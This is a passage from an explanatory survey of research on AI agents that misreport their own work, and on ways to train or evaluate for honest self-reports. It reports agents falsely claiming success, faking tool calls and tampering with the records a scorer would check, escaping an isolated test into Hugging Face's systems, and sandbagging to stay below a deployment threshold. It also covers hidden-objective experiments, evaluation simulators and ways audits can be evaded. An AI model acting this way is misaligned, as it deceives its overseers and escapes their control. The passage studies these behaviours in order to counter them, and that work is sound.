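Lyu and colleagues found a different pattern with other models. Their agents controlled a simulated robot in 25 tasks, such as hanging a mug on a rack. The researchers told the agents to end each attempt with a report and a yes-or-no statement on whether they had succeeded, but just over half of the attempts hit a limit on time or tool calls first. Each system made 75 attempts. The researchers tested Claude Opus 5 twice, once in their own control software (harness) and once in Anthropic's Claude Code.

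| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5, study's harness | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 55 | 37 | 34 |
| Failures correctly admitted | 70% | 37% | 29% |
| Failures reported as successes | 15% | 34% | 27% |
| Failures with no verdict | 15% | 29% | 44% |
| Success claims that were right | 95% | 73% | 73% |

The strongest system here, GPT-6 Astra, also gave the most informative self-reports. It succeeded 73% of the time overall, but 95% of the time when it claimed success, because it seldom claimed success after failing.

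All the missing verdicts in this table came from attempts that hit a limit on time or tool calls. Among failures with a verdict, Astra admitted 14 of 17 (82%), and both versions of Claude Opus 5 admitted 52%. The apparent difference between the two versions of Opus therefore came from how often they ran out of time. The six weaker systems together admitted 32 of 79 (41%), but they left most of their failures without a verdict, so this figure covers only a small and possibly unrepresentative part of their work.

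The two studies may disagree partly because the researchers asked for a verdict in different ways. The robot agents finished with a single command that included a direct question about whether they had succeeded. Kumar and colleagues' stronger agent had to choose a separate command to declare failure, and it never did so in about 9,100 calls to the model. Neither study varied how agents gave their verdict, and the two used different models and tasks.

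Smyth and colleagues' experiment with subagents also found no evidence that capability improves honesty. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were about as likely as less capable ones to mislead the reader when they had left a file unopened. An evaluator who wants to know how a particular agent reports its failures has to collect some of that agent's failures and read what it reported about them.

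### Statements by developers and METR

Developers have begun to report this behaviour in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's tests and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims". The card for Claude Opus 5 also says that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them, so the main agent could give a false report without inventing anything. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work.

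METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, also reports that models overclaim, according to Smyth and colleagues. It found more cheating on its hardest tasks and documented agents that fabricated accomplishments or presented them misleadingly. Kumar and colleagues' results are consistent with a link between overclaiming and difficulty. The stronger agent's success claims were right 88% of the time when it finished within ten steps, but only 41% when it took more than fifty. Smyth and colleagues suggest that overclaiming increases with difficulty because a harder task takes more work to finish but no more work to claim as finished.

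A log is good evidence against an agent's false report only if the agent cannot write to the log. In another incident, which METR investigated, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a 2026 test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents expected the scorer to inspect the records of their work, and some tried to tamper with those records. Smyth and colleagues report that METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

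### Error, habit or strategy

A record can show that a claim is false without showing why the agent made it. The agent may have been mistaken, may habitually end with good news, or may have been trying to get its work accepted. Tang and colleagues' annotations leave the cause undetermined for about 48% of the inaccurate self-reports.

Ignorance explains agents' false claims better in some studies than in others. The desktop and robot agents could not see the official result, so many of their false claims may have been misjudgements. Ignorance is a weaker explanation in the file reviews, where the agent's own record showed which files it had not opened, although an agent may lose track of this over a long job.

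Across all nine robot systems, agents claimed success after 74 failures but claimed failure after only two successes. This imbalance suggests that the mistakes were not random. However, some imbalance would be expected anyway, because an agent that wrongly thinks it has failed will often keep working, while one that wrongly thinks it has succeeded will stop and say so.

Reasoning traces provide further evidence of whether an agent knew its report was false, but they do not settle the question. In one of Kumar and colleagues' runs, the agent wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible," and later reported success. It may have hidden a failure it knew about, or tried something else and believed it worked. Of the 64 false success claims, 61 mentioned no obstacle, even though the traces of failed runs often recorded repeated difficulties. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence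 of strategic deception, but they did not design their study to look for it.

Smyth and colleagues consider two ways that training could produce the behaviour. Evaluators may have rewarded convincing reports of unfinished work, as they may reward inflated confidence. Or training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they claimed, and so never learned to distinguish finishing a task from saying they had finished. Both would result in the same false reports, so telling them apart would require experiments on training.

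The records also rarely show whether anyone believed the report. No human read the reports in the benchmarks, and "misleading" in the file-review study describes a report's text rather than its effect. In the developers' conversations, researchers can see the false claims that someone challenged. But when a developer read a false claim and went on to the next task, the log doesn't show whether she believed it, ignored it or checked the work herself.

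## Training models to report honestly on themselves

If training can teach agents to claim work they never did, it might also teach them to report honestly. But an evaluator who tries to reward true reports and penalise false ones can reward only the reports she believes are true. Suppose the manager rewards her coding agent for correctly reporting whether each repair worked. She can see whether the invoices go out, but she never notices when a repaired program rounds some totals down by a penny. The agent then gets more reward for calling that repair a success than for describing the fault.

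The evaluator's mistakes do harm when the agent can predict them. If she instead misjudged a random 20% of repairs, an honest report would earn the reward 80% of the time and a false one only 20%, so the agent would do better by reporting honestly.

### The guarded diamond

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, described this difficulty as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while human evaluators watch through a camera. A thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens and leaves with the real diamond. The evaluators see nothing wrong, but the system may have tracked the theft. They want to train it to report what it has worked out when they ask whether the diamond is safe. Latent here means that the knowledge concerns something the person asking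 cannot observe.

A system could learn to answer such questions either by reporting its own best guess about the diamond or by predicting what someone watching the camera would conclude.

| Situation | Honest system's answer | Answer that predicts the evaluator's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | Safe | Safe |
| Diamond visibly gone | Gone | Gone |
| Diamond gone, photograph over the lens | Gone | Safe |

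If training covers only the first two situations, both systems give the same answers and earn the same reward. If it also covers the third and the photograph fools the evaluators, the honest system earns less than the other. Evaluators who planted the photograph themselves could reward the honest answer. But the other system could then learn to predict what people who know about photographs would conclude, and it would still give the wrong answer about any trick the evaluators had not thought of.

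### The impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this argument into mathematics. They represent the world as a network of causes and effects, and a system's beliefs as its own version of that network. When someone asks about a variable $Y$, the answer $y$ is honest if the system's beliefs make it at least as probable as any alternative:

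$$\Pr(Y=y\mid \text{observations})\ \ge\ \Pr(Y=\hat y\mid \text{observations})\quad\text{for every }\hat y.$$

An answer is truthful if it is correct. A football referee who believes and repeats a linesman's mistaken report is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, honesty and truthfulness coincide for a system with enough capability and information, so rewarding true answers looks like a promising way to train honesty.

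Their next theorem concerns an evaluator who makes learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if the system's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth, as with the penny that the manager never notices. Every system that earns the maximum reward is then dishonest, because it gives the answers the evaluator will believe. They call such a system an evaluation simulator.

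The impossibility theorem covers the more favourable case in which the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other conditions. Let $D$ be the system's answer, $Y^*$ the most probable true value and $E$ the evaluator's verdict. A system could aim for $D=Y^*$ or, like the evaluation simulator, for $D=E$. Since $E$ always equals $Y^*$ during training, a system with either goal gives the same answers and earns the maximum reward. In some new condition the evaluator would be wrong, and the two goals would require different answers. A training method that does not distinguish between systems that perform equally well in training may therefore produce the evaluation simulator.

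The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't give a probability of failure. A method that produced an honest system 99 times out of 100 would be consistent with the theorem.

Indifference is the assumption that a practical method might avoid, because real training finds some solutions more easily than others. Honest reporting may be easier to learn than evaluation simulation, which requires a model of the evaluator as well as of the facts. But language models first learn to predict human writing, so they may already be good at working out what a person would conclude. The theorem covers only feedback that depends on behaviour, so developers could also use evidence from inside the model, as Friedl and colleagues suggest for future work.

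Some of their other assumptions make the problem easier than it is in practice. For example, they assume that developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, so that a question means the same thing to both.

Economists have designed rules that make honesty profitable, such as auctions in which bidders do best by stating what an item is really worth to them. Those rules have to reward honesty every time, but developers want an AI system that stays honest after training, when its answers are no longer rewarded.

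### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method by Manas Joglekar and colleagues that rewards honesty separately. The model answers a user, then receives an instruction to write a report called a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession for accuracy and completeness. This score does not affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated on a task keeps any reward it got by cheating and can earn more by admitting it.

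In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences without making sure the counts were right. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so the share of violations left unconfessed would be higher. It would be about 9% if the model broke an instruction in half of the cases, and 22% if it broke one in a fifth.

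Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honest confessions can earn a model more reward even though the model grading them has no answer key and might be fooled. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so cheating is more likely to be rewarded. If it then denies cheating in its confession, the denial might also fool the grader half of the time. But if it admits cheating, it can show exactly how it cheated, and the grader can easily confirm this. An honest confession earns more reward whenever the grader is more likely to accept the admission than to believe the denial.

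An experiment with the word-count task supports this argument. The researchers used the same weak model to grade both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to fool the grader with false word counts, so the grader caught fewer bad answers as training went on. The confessions became more accurate over the same period, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

The argument is weaker when the grader would struggle to understand the fault even after someone pointed it out. Suppose a grader accepts 98% of confessions that omit a subtle fault, but misunderstands 10% of those that explain it and marks them as inaccurate. Omitting the fault then earns the reward more often. In Arbital's example of a hidden message, a short proof can show that the message is there but not that it is absent. Similarly, graders can confirm many admissions, but a confession that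 reports no fault may be as hard to check as the original work.

The tests also provide little evidence about models that have a reason to hide something from the confession grader. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, the main change was that it more often reported the failure instead of saying it was unsure whether it had misbehaved. OpenAI attributes almost all of the remaining missed violations to ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had not noticed. Training therefore seems to have made the reports more thorough and decisive, which is useful but different from making a model abandon a lie.

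Results got worse on one test, which concerned sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). The model had read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, it admitted in many of its confessions that it had submitted wrong answers, but did not explain that it had done so to stay below the limit. An evaluator trying to measure the model's ability would need that explanation.

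Barak and colleagues also point out that a confession follows a fixed structure, so it may miss problems that nobody thought to ask about, which a reasoning trace can reveal by accident. In their preliminary comparison, evaluators often did worse with confessions than with reasoning traces, though many of the tests concerned the influence of hints and biases, which is not a clear violation to confess.

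The grader doesn't need correct answers, so developers could add confessions to all of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning, which covers far more varied work than a special set of honesty tests could. In January 2026, Barak and colleagues said they wanted to test this at a larger scale.

### Training on admitted mistakes

Another approach is to teach honesty where developers know the truth and hope that it carries over to cases where they don't. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations built from 385 school-level questions. Each question appeared twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the example reply was always honest. By imitating these examples, the model learned both to make occasional false statements and to admit them, and it had no grader to persuade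 during training.

The researchers then gave the model longer jobs, each with a hidden objective. In one, it had to plan a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside email address. In another, it had to act as a tutor while trying to obtain the student's email address. They instructed it to keep the objective confidential and questioned it afterwards.

The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective. The fine-tuned version almost always admitted having one, and confessed at most 1% of the time when it had none. Its F1 score was 0.98, compared with 0 for the original. It also revealed 28% to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, while the original revealed none. In three of the four tasks, it revealed just as much when its instructions supplied an innocent cover story.

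Two further experiments suggest why the training worked. In the first, Li and colleagues trained the model on the admissions alone, with the false answers already written into the conversation, and most of the benefit disappeared. The original model was already 99% accurate at saying whether such answers were true, so there was little dishonesty to correct. In the second, they trained the model to give false answers without the admissions, which reduced this accuracy to 72%. The full method therefore creates some dishonesty and then trains the model to overcome it.

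The second experiment used difficult questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong. When the training examples labelled the answers correctly, contradicting what the model apparently believed, most of the effect on hidden objectives disappeared. When the examples followed the model's mistaken beliefs, much of the effect returned. This is the theorem's distinction between truthfulness and honesty. If evaluators who know less than the system label its correct statements as false, they may train it to say what they believe instead of what it believes.

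It is unclear how far the results apply to a dishonest system, because the hidden objectives were written in the model's instructions and the model only had to repeat text it could still read. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an objective acquired through training might be different, and that the model might be unable to describe it.

The model also had no motive for secrecy beyond an instruction, and the training made it less likely to follow such instructions in general. When a developer's instruction conflicted with a user's, GPT-4.1 followed the developer's 72% of the time before training and 61% afterwards. Li and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the result, but they recommend tests in which the model can confess honestly without disobeying an instruction.

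After the training, the model still completed hidden objectives about as often as before and was just as good at avoiding detection while it worked. A developer could keep the original model for ordinary work and use the fine-tuned copy only for questioning. When the researchers tried this on GPT-4.1's records, the copy was slightly worse at detecting hidden objectives, revealed fewer details and was more easily diverted by a cover story.

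### A separate reporting persona

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, also separate reporting from ordinary work. They train an adapter, a small set of additional weights that can be switched on or off. They leave it off while the model answers, then switch it on and ask the model to review its answer and end with a verdict of pass or fail. Because the adapter cannot affect the model's behavior while switched off, developers can train a very cautious reviewer without making the model less useful.

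To produce the reviews used for training, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 create pairs of instructions for the same task, one neutral and one designed to provoke a fault. For example, one might ask for an essay review, and the other might ask for the same review but add that it should avoid upsetting the writer. Claude then compared the target model's two responses, with access to the instructions behind each. The comparison revealed influences that a reader of one response would miss. If a reader could have written the reviews from the response alone, the adapter would most easily learn to imitate that reader, which would make it an evaluation simulator.

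They tested the method on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in a reward model and to deny doing so. One of these biases favours giving countries' populations in brackets, even when irrelevant. Half of the test responses exploited such biases.

| Reviewer | Faulty responses detected | Clean responses passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dishonest model itself | 0% | 100% | 50% |
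| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46% | 98% | 72% |
| Dishonest model with the adapter | 97% | 95% | 96% |

The adapter did just as well when Dietz and colleagues removed reward hacking and three related topics from its training data. This is good evidence that the training carried over to a fault nobody had taught it to report. The figures are for the best of two to four wordings of the request for a review, and the researchers trained each version of the adapter only once.

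A 95% pass rate for clean responses would still produce many false alarms if faults were rare. If 1 response in 100 were faulty, only about 17% of the responses the adapter flagged would be faulty.

The gap between 72% and 96% could reflect the adapter's training in writing reviews, which the ordinary Llama model lacked, as well as any gain from access to the model's internal state. Dietz and colleagues tried to separate these effects in a small Gemma model by training one adapter on Gemma's own responses and another on Qwen's. They then swapped the instructions attached to the test responses so that the instructions no longer matched the responses. Accuracy fell by 9.2 points for the adapter trained on Gemma's responses and by 4.5 for the one trained on Qwen's. Gemma had not produced Qwen's responses, so they attribute the 4.5 points to cues in the text and the remaining 4.7 to self-knowledge.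 They describe this as an approximation, since other differences between the two sets of responses could also matter.

The adapter wasn't rewarded for persuading anyone either, but other people can manipulate it. An automated attacker got it to pass harmful answers after about four attempts. Adding a sentence about such attacks to the request protected the adapter for a Qwen model through 50 further attempts, but did not help with Gemma.

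Other comparisons give simpler methods some support. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tested several methods on a range of models that lie, and the best were fine-tuning on general examples of avoiding deception and adding a prompt that encourages honesty. Training a separate lie detector has been less successful. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, found that on unfamiliar kinds of lies, their trained detectors barely outperformed models simply prompted to look for lies. Larger prompted models often beat the trained detectors.

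### Whether a model can know what it is asked

All of these methods can at best make a model report what it has access to. A model may leave a fault out of its report because it is hiding the fault or because it cannot detect it, and these causes need different remedies.

Models seem to have some access to facts about themselves. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues found that language models could predict some of their own behaviour better than other models trained on records of that behaviour could. Li and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Jan Betley and others in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code could say that their code was insecure.

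Models can also sometimes recognise their own lies. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) asks a model what it believes without pressure, then checks whether it contradicts that belief when a prompt pressures it to lie. The 30 models tested readily lied under pressure and acknowledged it in later self-reports. In such cases, the model already has the relevant information, and training only has to get the model to report it.

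The dishonest Llama model provides some evidence about knowledge acquired in training. Dietz and colleagues switched on the adapter in an empty conversation and asked about hidden objectives or biases. The model often listed invented biases it had learned, such as asking for tips when writing in German. But many of its reviews also cited a fictional Oxford study, which suggests it had read descriptions of the biases during training. A model might be less able to describe a goal it learned only from rewards.

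The adapter was very poor at detecting invented statistics unless its training included examples of them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model must distinguish recalling something from making it up to recognise an invented figure, and that the model may produce the figure without representing it as false. If so, a model could honestly tell the evaluator that it had invented nothing.

Researchers need to know what a model believes before they can tell a lie from a mistake. Cooney, Africa and Irving show in *Did you lie?* that many models trained to lie for experiments do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, so the successes and failures of earlier lie detectors are hard to interpret. The three researchers built 13 new test models and used reasoning traces to verify the models' hidden beliefs.

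Researchers can also study falsehoods that they did not create for the purpose. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* uses Chinese models trained to censor politically sensitive topics. Qwen3 models often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests, but sometimes answer correctly, which indicates that they have the knowledge. Researchers can check these answers against the historical record, but they could not do the same for information that only the model had.

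## Designing evaluations that do not depend on trusting the report

No training method guarantees honest reports, so evaluators need procedures that give good verdicts even when some reports are false. Choosing a procedure should start with a measurement, because the same report can help one evaluator and mislead another.

### Testing evaluators with and without the report

The basic test uses answers that someone has already checked. Comparable evaluators judge them, some with the system's report and some without, and the tester scores their judgments of right and wrong answers separately. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) does this for AI advice by counting how often people follow right advice, follow wrong advice, override right advice and override wrong advice.

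Feedback that raises average accuracy can still cause considerable harm. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiography students became 4.4 points more accurate after seeing an AI system's feedback on medical images. Their accuracy rose by 13.0 points when the AI was right and fell by 9.6 when it was wrong. At these effect sizes, the average gain would disappear only if the AI were wrong on about 58% of images. If each mistake the AI caused did four times as much harm as each one it prevented would have done, the break-even error rate would be 25%.

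The test should also include evaluators of different ability. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The two groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so the difference between them would not have appeared in a test without wrong suggestions. The answer-only baseline is still needed because these figures don't show how accurate either group would have been with no suggestion.

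An evaluator's job title is a poor substitute for a baseline measured without AI. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay participants on tutoring decisions and found no significant difference between them when they had no AI suggestions. When the AI gave only a wrong label, 66% of the tutors' decisions were wrong, compared with 76% of the lay participants'. The groups did not differ significantly when the AI gave written reasoning, which may have cancelled the tutors' advantage. But the tutors did better when the AI combined reasoning with highlighted text.

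The main drawback is the number of judgements needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false positives from 50% to 60%, a tester needs nearly 400 independent judgements of wrong answers with the report and as many without it. Detecting a rise to 55% takes nearly 1,600 of each. Collecting this many judgements is cheap with an AI evaluator but expensive with people.

A test on fixed answers can also miss how the evaluator influences the system. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, and the operators' biopsy recommendations did not improve. Similarly, a manager who writes vague instructions may get worse work from a coding agent than the programmer who tested it did.

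### What an explanation could be worth

If a report makes no difference in this test, the evaluator may have ignored useful information, or there may have been nothing useful to add. Guo and colleagues separate these possibilities by comparing people with an ideal reasoner. Let $R_\varnothing$ be the ideal reasoner's expected payoff when it knows only how common each outcome is, $R_X$ its payoff when it sees everything about the case, and $R_H$ its payoff when it sees only the decisions people made without the explanation. They define

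$$\text{theoretic value}=R_X-R_\varnothing,\qquad \text{complementary value}=R_X-R_H.$$

The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain from the information in the case. The complementary value is the part of that gain that people's own decisions do not already capture. Suppose half of the answers in a test are right, so the ideal reasoner scores 50% with no information. It would score 90% using all the information in each case and 60% using only the evaluator's unaided verdicts. The theoretic value is 40 points (90 minus 50) and the complementary value is 30 (90 minus 60). If an explanation raises the evaluator's accuracy from 60% to 65%, its behavioural value is 5 points, which leaves 25 of the possible 30 points unrealised.

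Guo and colleagues applied this to two earlier experiments. In the first, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and their unaided judgements contained little useful information. Highlighting the words that influenced an AI model's output made them 10 points more accurate, and showing similar reviews made them 8 points more accurate. Highlighting random words made them 7 points more accurate. The confidence intervals for these gains overlap, so much of the benefit may have come from something other than the explanations' content, such as closer reading. Tests that compare judgements with and without an explanation therefore benefit from a third condition, in which the explanation is meaningless.

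In the second experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. The explanations could add little to what people already worked out for themselves. Guo and colleagues recommend first testing people without explanations, which could have predicted this result before the full experiment.

They also used an AI model, Qwen3-14B, as a simulated evaluator. It had to judge whether another model's training data included toxic comments, given up to five features that an interpretability tool had found in that model's internal activity. The ideal reasoner gained almost nothing from features beyond the third. Qwen kept improving, but it was only 4 points more accurate with all five than with none. In this case, the evaluator could have got much more out of the features.

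The ideal reasoner's score is hard to estimate when each case is a long text, because every case is unique, so the right answer can look perfectly predictable. Guo and colleagues group similar cases and check the estimate on new data. The method also requires a correct answer for each test case.

### Judging before reading

An evaluator who records a verdict before reading the report can compare the two. Designers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps with 199 people, who had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time suggested answers. Some participants answered before seeing its suggestion, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button.

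| Condition | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Any of the three forcing steps | 57% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy was barely different with forcing because people made less use of the AI's correct suggestions. The overall figures imply that when the AI was right, accuracy was about 67% with forcing and 72% without it. Forcing is therefore most useful when the AI is often wrong or its mistakes are serious. The three forcing steps did not differ significantly, so this experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting.

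*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) is a more direct test of answering before seeing the AI's advice. Trainee teachers read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading AI advice treated the silence as a lack of engagement.

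When the advice was misleading, trainees who answered before reading it had 1.9 times the odds of choosing both the plan and the reason that experts preferred, compared with those who read it first. If 40% of those who read the advice first had chosen correctly, about 56% of those who answered first would have done so. When the advice was good, answering first made no significant difference, but the confidence interval includes a substantial loss. If 70% of those who read good advice first were right, the figure for those who answered first could plausibly be from 58% to 72%.

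Other results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. In Recchia and colleagues' study, the freelancers all gave an estimate before reading GPT-4's argument but still became more confident in its wrong answers. Forcing also takes effort, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can overload people and make their work worse.

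An AI evaluator can judge an answer with and without the report in separate runs, so the first verdict cannot influence the second. In Howe and Carroll's experiment, the harmful traces were those that turned a correct rejection into an approval. A developer could have a stronger evaluator review every answer that is rejected without the report but approved with it. This requires an extra run for each answer, and some of these approvals will be justified because the report contains evidence the evaluator lacked. It also misses wrong answers that the evaluator would have accepted without the report.

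### Asking for claims that someone can check

"All tests pass" is useless to the manager, but she could ask her coding agent for the totals the repaired program produces for ten of last month's invoices and compare them with the paper copies. This works best if she chooses the invoices herself, since the agent might otherwise pick ten it knows are right.

*AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong AI answers only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. That fits the experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which sources helped but most people never opened one. If a claim refers to a log that the agent cannot alter, software can check the claim against the log, as Smyth and colleagues did with lists of opened files.

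Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation can be useful without being verifiable. A warning that a system is unreliable on a certain kind of question can persuade people to rely on their own knowledge, even though it doesn't help them verify any particular answer. The distinction matters when the system benefits from having its answers accepted, because it can easily omit such a warning without penalty.

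Evaluating an agent on checkable claims can also draw its effort away from the rest of its work. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom in which workers neglect tasks that their employer can't measure. In its version, an agent divides limited effort among many aspects of its work, and the evaluation rewards only some of them. If the agent responds to those rewards at all, it gives the unrewarded aspects too little effort. For example, if the manager always checks invoice totals, she may get accurate totals but careless handling of customers' addresses.

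Wang and Huang argue that the problem grows with the number of tools an agent uses, because any two tools can go wrong in combination. Suppose each tool needs one check and each pair of tools needs another. Five tools then require 15 checks, and 20 tools require 210. An evaluator who has time for three checks per tool can cover everything with five tools but only 29% with 20.

This calculation counts every aspect equally, although some matter far more than others. A check on the final outcome can also cover many combinations at once. If an invoice reaches the right customer with the right total, every tool involved probably worked correctly. Park and Choi's measured sign-ups were such a check, though even that measure rewarded removing a useful verification step.

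### Auditing at random

An evaluator who cannot check every report can check some of them at random. The following example is an illustration with invented payoffs. Suppose a system gains $g$ from a false claim of success that nobody detects and loses $L$ if someone detects it, while an honest report of failure earns nothing. The evaluator audits each report with probability $p$, and an audit exposes a false claim with probability $d$. A false claim is then worth

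$$(1-pd)\,g-pd\,L,$$

on average, so honesty pays at least as well when

$$pd\ \ge\ \frac{g}{g+L}.$$

With $g=1$ and $L=4$, the evaluator has to expose at least 20% of all false claims.

| False claims that an audit exposes | Reports to audit |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 87% | 23% |
| 60% | 33% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 20% | 100% |
| 15% | No rate is high enough |

The 60% and 87% rows use the recall of the two detectors that Yang and colleagues tested on agents' reports. In the last row, a false claim is still worth 0.25 on average even though the evaluator audits everything. The evaluator's capability therefore limits what auditing can achieve, no matter how much auditing the evaluator does.

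A larger penalty looks like an easy remedy. If the evaluator audits every report and exposes 15% of false claims, a penalty of about 5.7 would be enough. But audits also make mistakes about honest reports. Suppose they wrongly condemn a share $f$ of these, at the same penalty. Honesty then pays only if

$$p\,\big[d\,g+(d-f)\,L\big]\ \ge\ g.$$

With $d$ at 50% and $f$ at 10%, the evaluator must audit 48% of reports under the original penalty of 4, instead of 40%. If $f$ equals $d$, her audits cannot tell false reports from honest ones, so even a severe penalty does not help, and she can deter false claims only by exposing every one.

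An average detection rate can hide kinds of false claims that audits rarely catch. Suppose audits expose 90% of false claims about tests but only 10% of false claims about security, and the evaluator audits 40% of reports. She exposes 36% of the false claims about tests, which is enough to deter them, but only 4% of those about security. A system trained under these audits could learn to be honest about tests and still overclaim about security. The evaluator can look for such gaps by planting known false claims of each kind among the reports and counting how many of each her auditors find.

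The formula applies most directly during training, when $g$ and $L$ can be actual rewards. After deployment, a developer may retrain or withdraw a system because of an audit, but the possibility deters the system only if it tends to avoid being retrained or withdrawn.

Random audits also show how often reports are false, even when they deter nobody. If 100 perfect audits find no false claims, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3%. If an audit catches a false claim only half the time, the limit is about 6%. The sample has to be random because user complaints reveal only the faults users notice.

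### Choosing between two systems

An evaluator can compare reports from different systems instead of checking them against a record. In Hörner and Onuchic's model, only one of two chatbots is informed, and it tells the truth as long as the judge favors the more extreme answer when both seem plausible.

Without that rule, safe guesses would have a large advantage. If the judge's estimate is off by at most 0.5 on the scale from −1 to 1, an uninformed chatbot that always answers 0 will be consistent with the estimate 50% of the time, compared with 25% for one that always answers 1.

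Hörner and Onuchic model an evaluator who tries to tell an informed chatbot from an uninformed one. They prove that she can't identify the informed chatbot more often by committing to a different rule in advance or by holding a longer debate. In their basic model, the uninformed chatbot's invented answers are distributed the same way as true ones, so she can't recognise them by their content alone. When some truths are more likely than others, the uninformed chatbot avoids the most extreme answers.

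The result holds only if one chatbot is better informed than the other and each chatbot's only objective is to be chosen. It offers no protection if both are uninformed or if they coordinate. It also assumes that the judge follows the right rule. Hörner and Onuchic cite evidence that people prefer answers that match their existing beliefs, which would encourage chatbots to agree with the user.

### Peer prediction

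Peer prediction scores a system by how much its answer helps to predict other systems' answers, so nobody needs to know the correct answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies this idea from economics to language models.

In a talk on the paper, Qiu and colleagues ask how many times a small circle turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle three times as wide. The answer is four, because travelling around the circle adds a turn, but most people say three. Someone who knows the answer can guess that others will say three, whereas people who say three are unlikely to predict that anyone will say four. Better-informed people can thus predict the answers of less-informed people more easily than the reverse.

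A system can game a scheme that asks it for its own answer and a prediction of its peer's, then rewards it for predicting well and for being hard to predict. It can predict its peer honestly and answer the question at random, which makes its own answer unpredictable without lowering its prediction score.

The repaired version asks each system only for its answer. A separate model, which Qiu and colleagues call the expert although it can be very weak, estimates the probability of a peer's answer before and after reading the first system's answer. If $A_s$ is the answer under evaluation and $A_t$ is the peer's, the score is

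$$\log P(A_t\mid A_s)-\log P(A_t).$$

If reading an answer raises the predicted probability of the peer's answer from 40% to 60%, the score is about 0.41. If it lowers the probability to 20%, the score is about −0.69. A random answer no longer scores well because it doesn't help predict the peer's answer.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers form an equilibrium if all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. No model then gains by lying while the others are honest, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher reward. If their starting beliefs differ, the result still holds approximately when the group is large and varied enough. The predicting model also has to be honest, so the scheme rewards it for accurate probabilities.

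Even when these conditions hold, a system gets no reward for admitting a flaw that only it knows about, because the admission does not help predict what the others will say. Systems that collude can also score well with false answers. In the talk, Qiu and colleagues suggest using large, diverse groups to address both problems, but they call this a heuristic.

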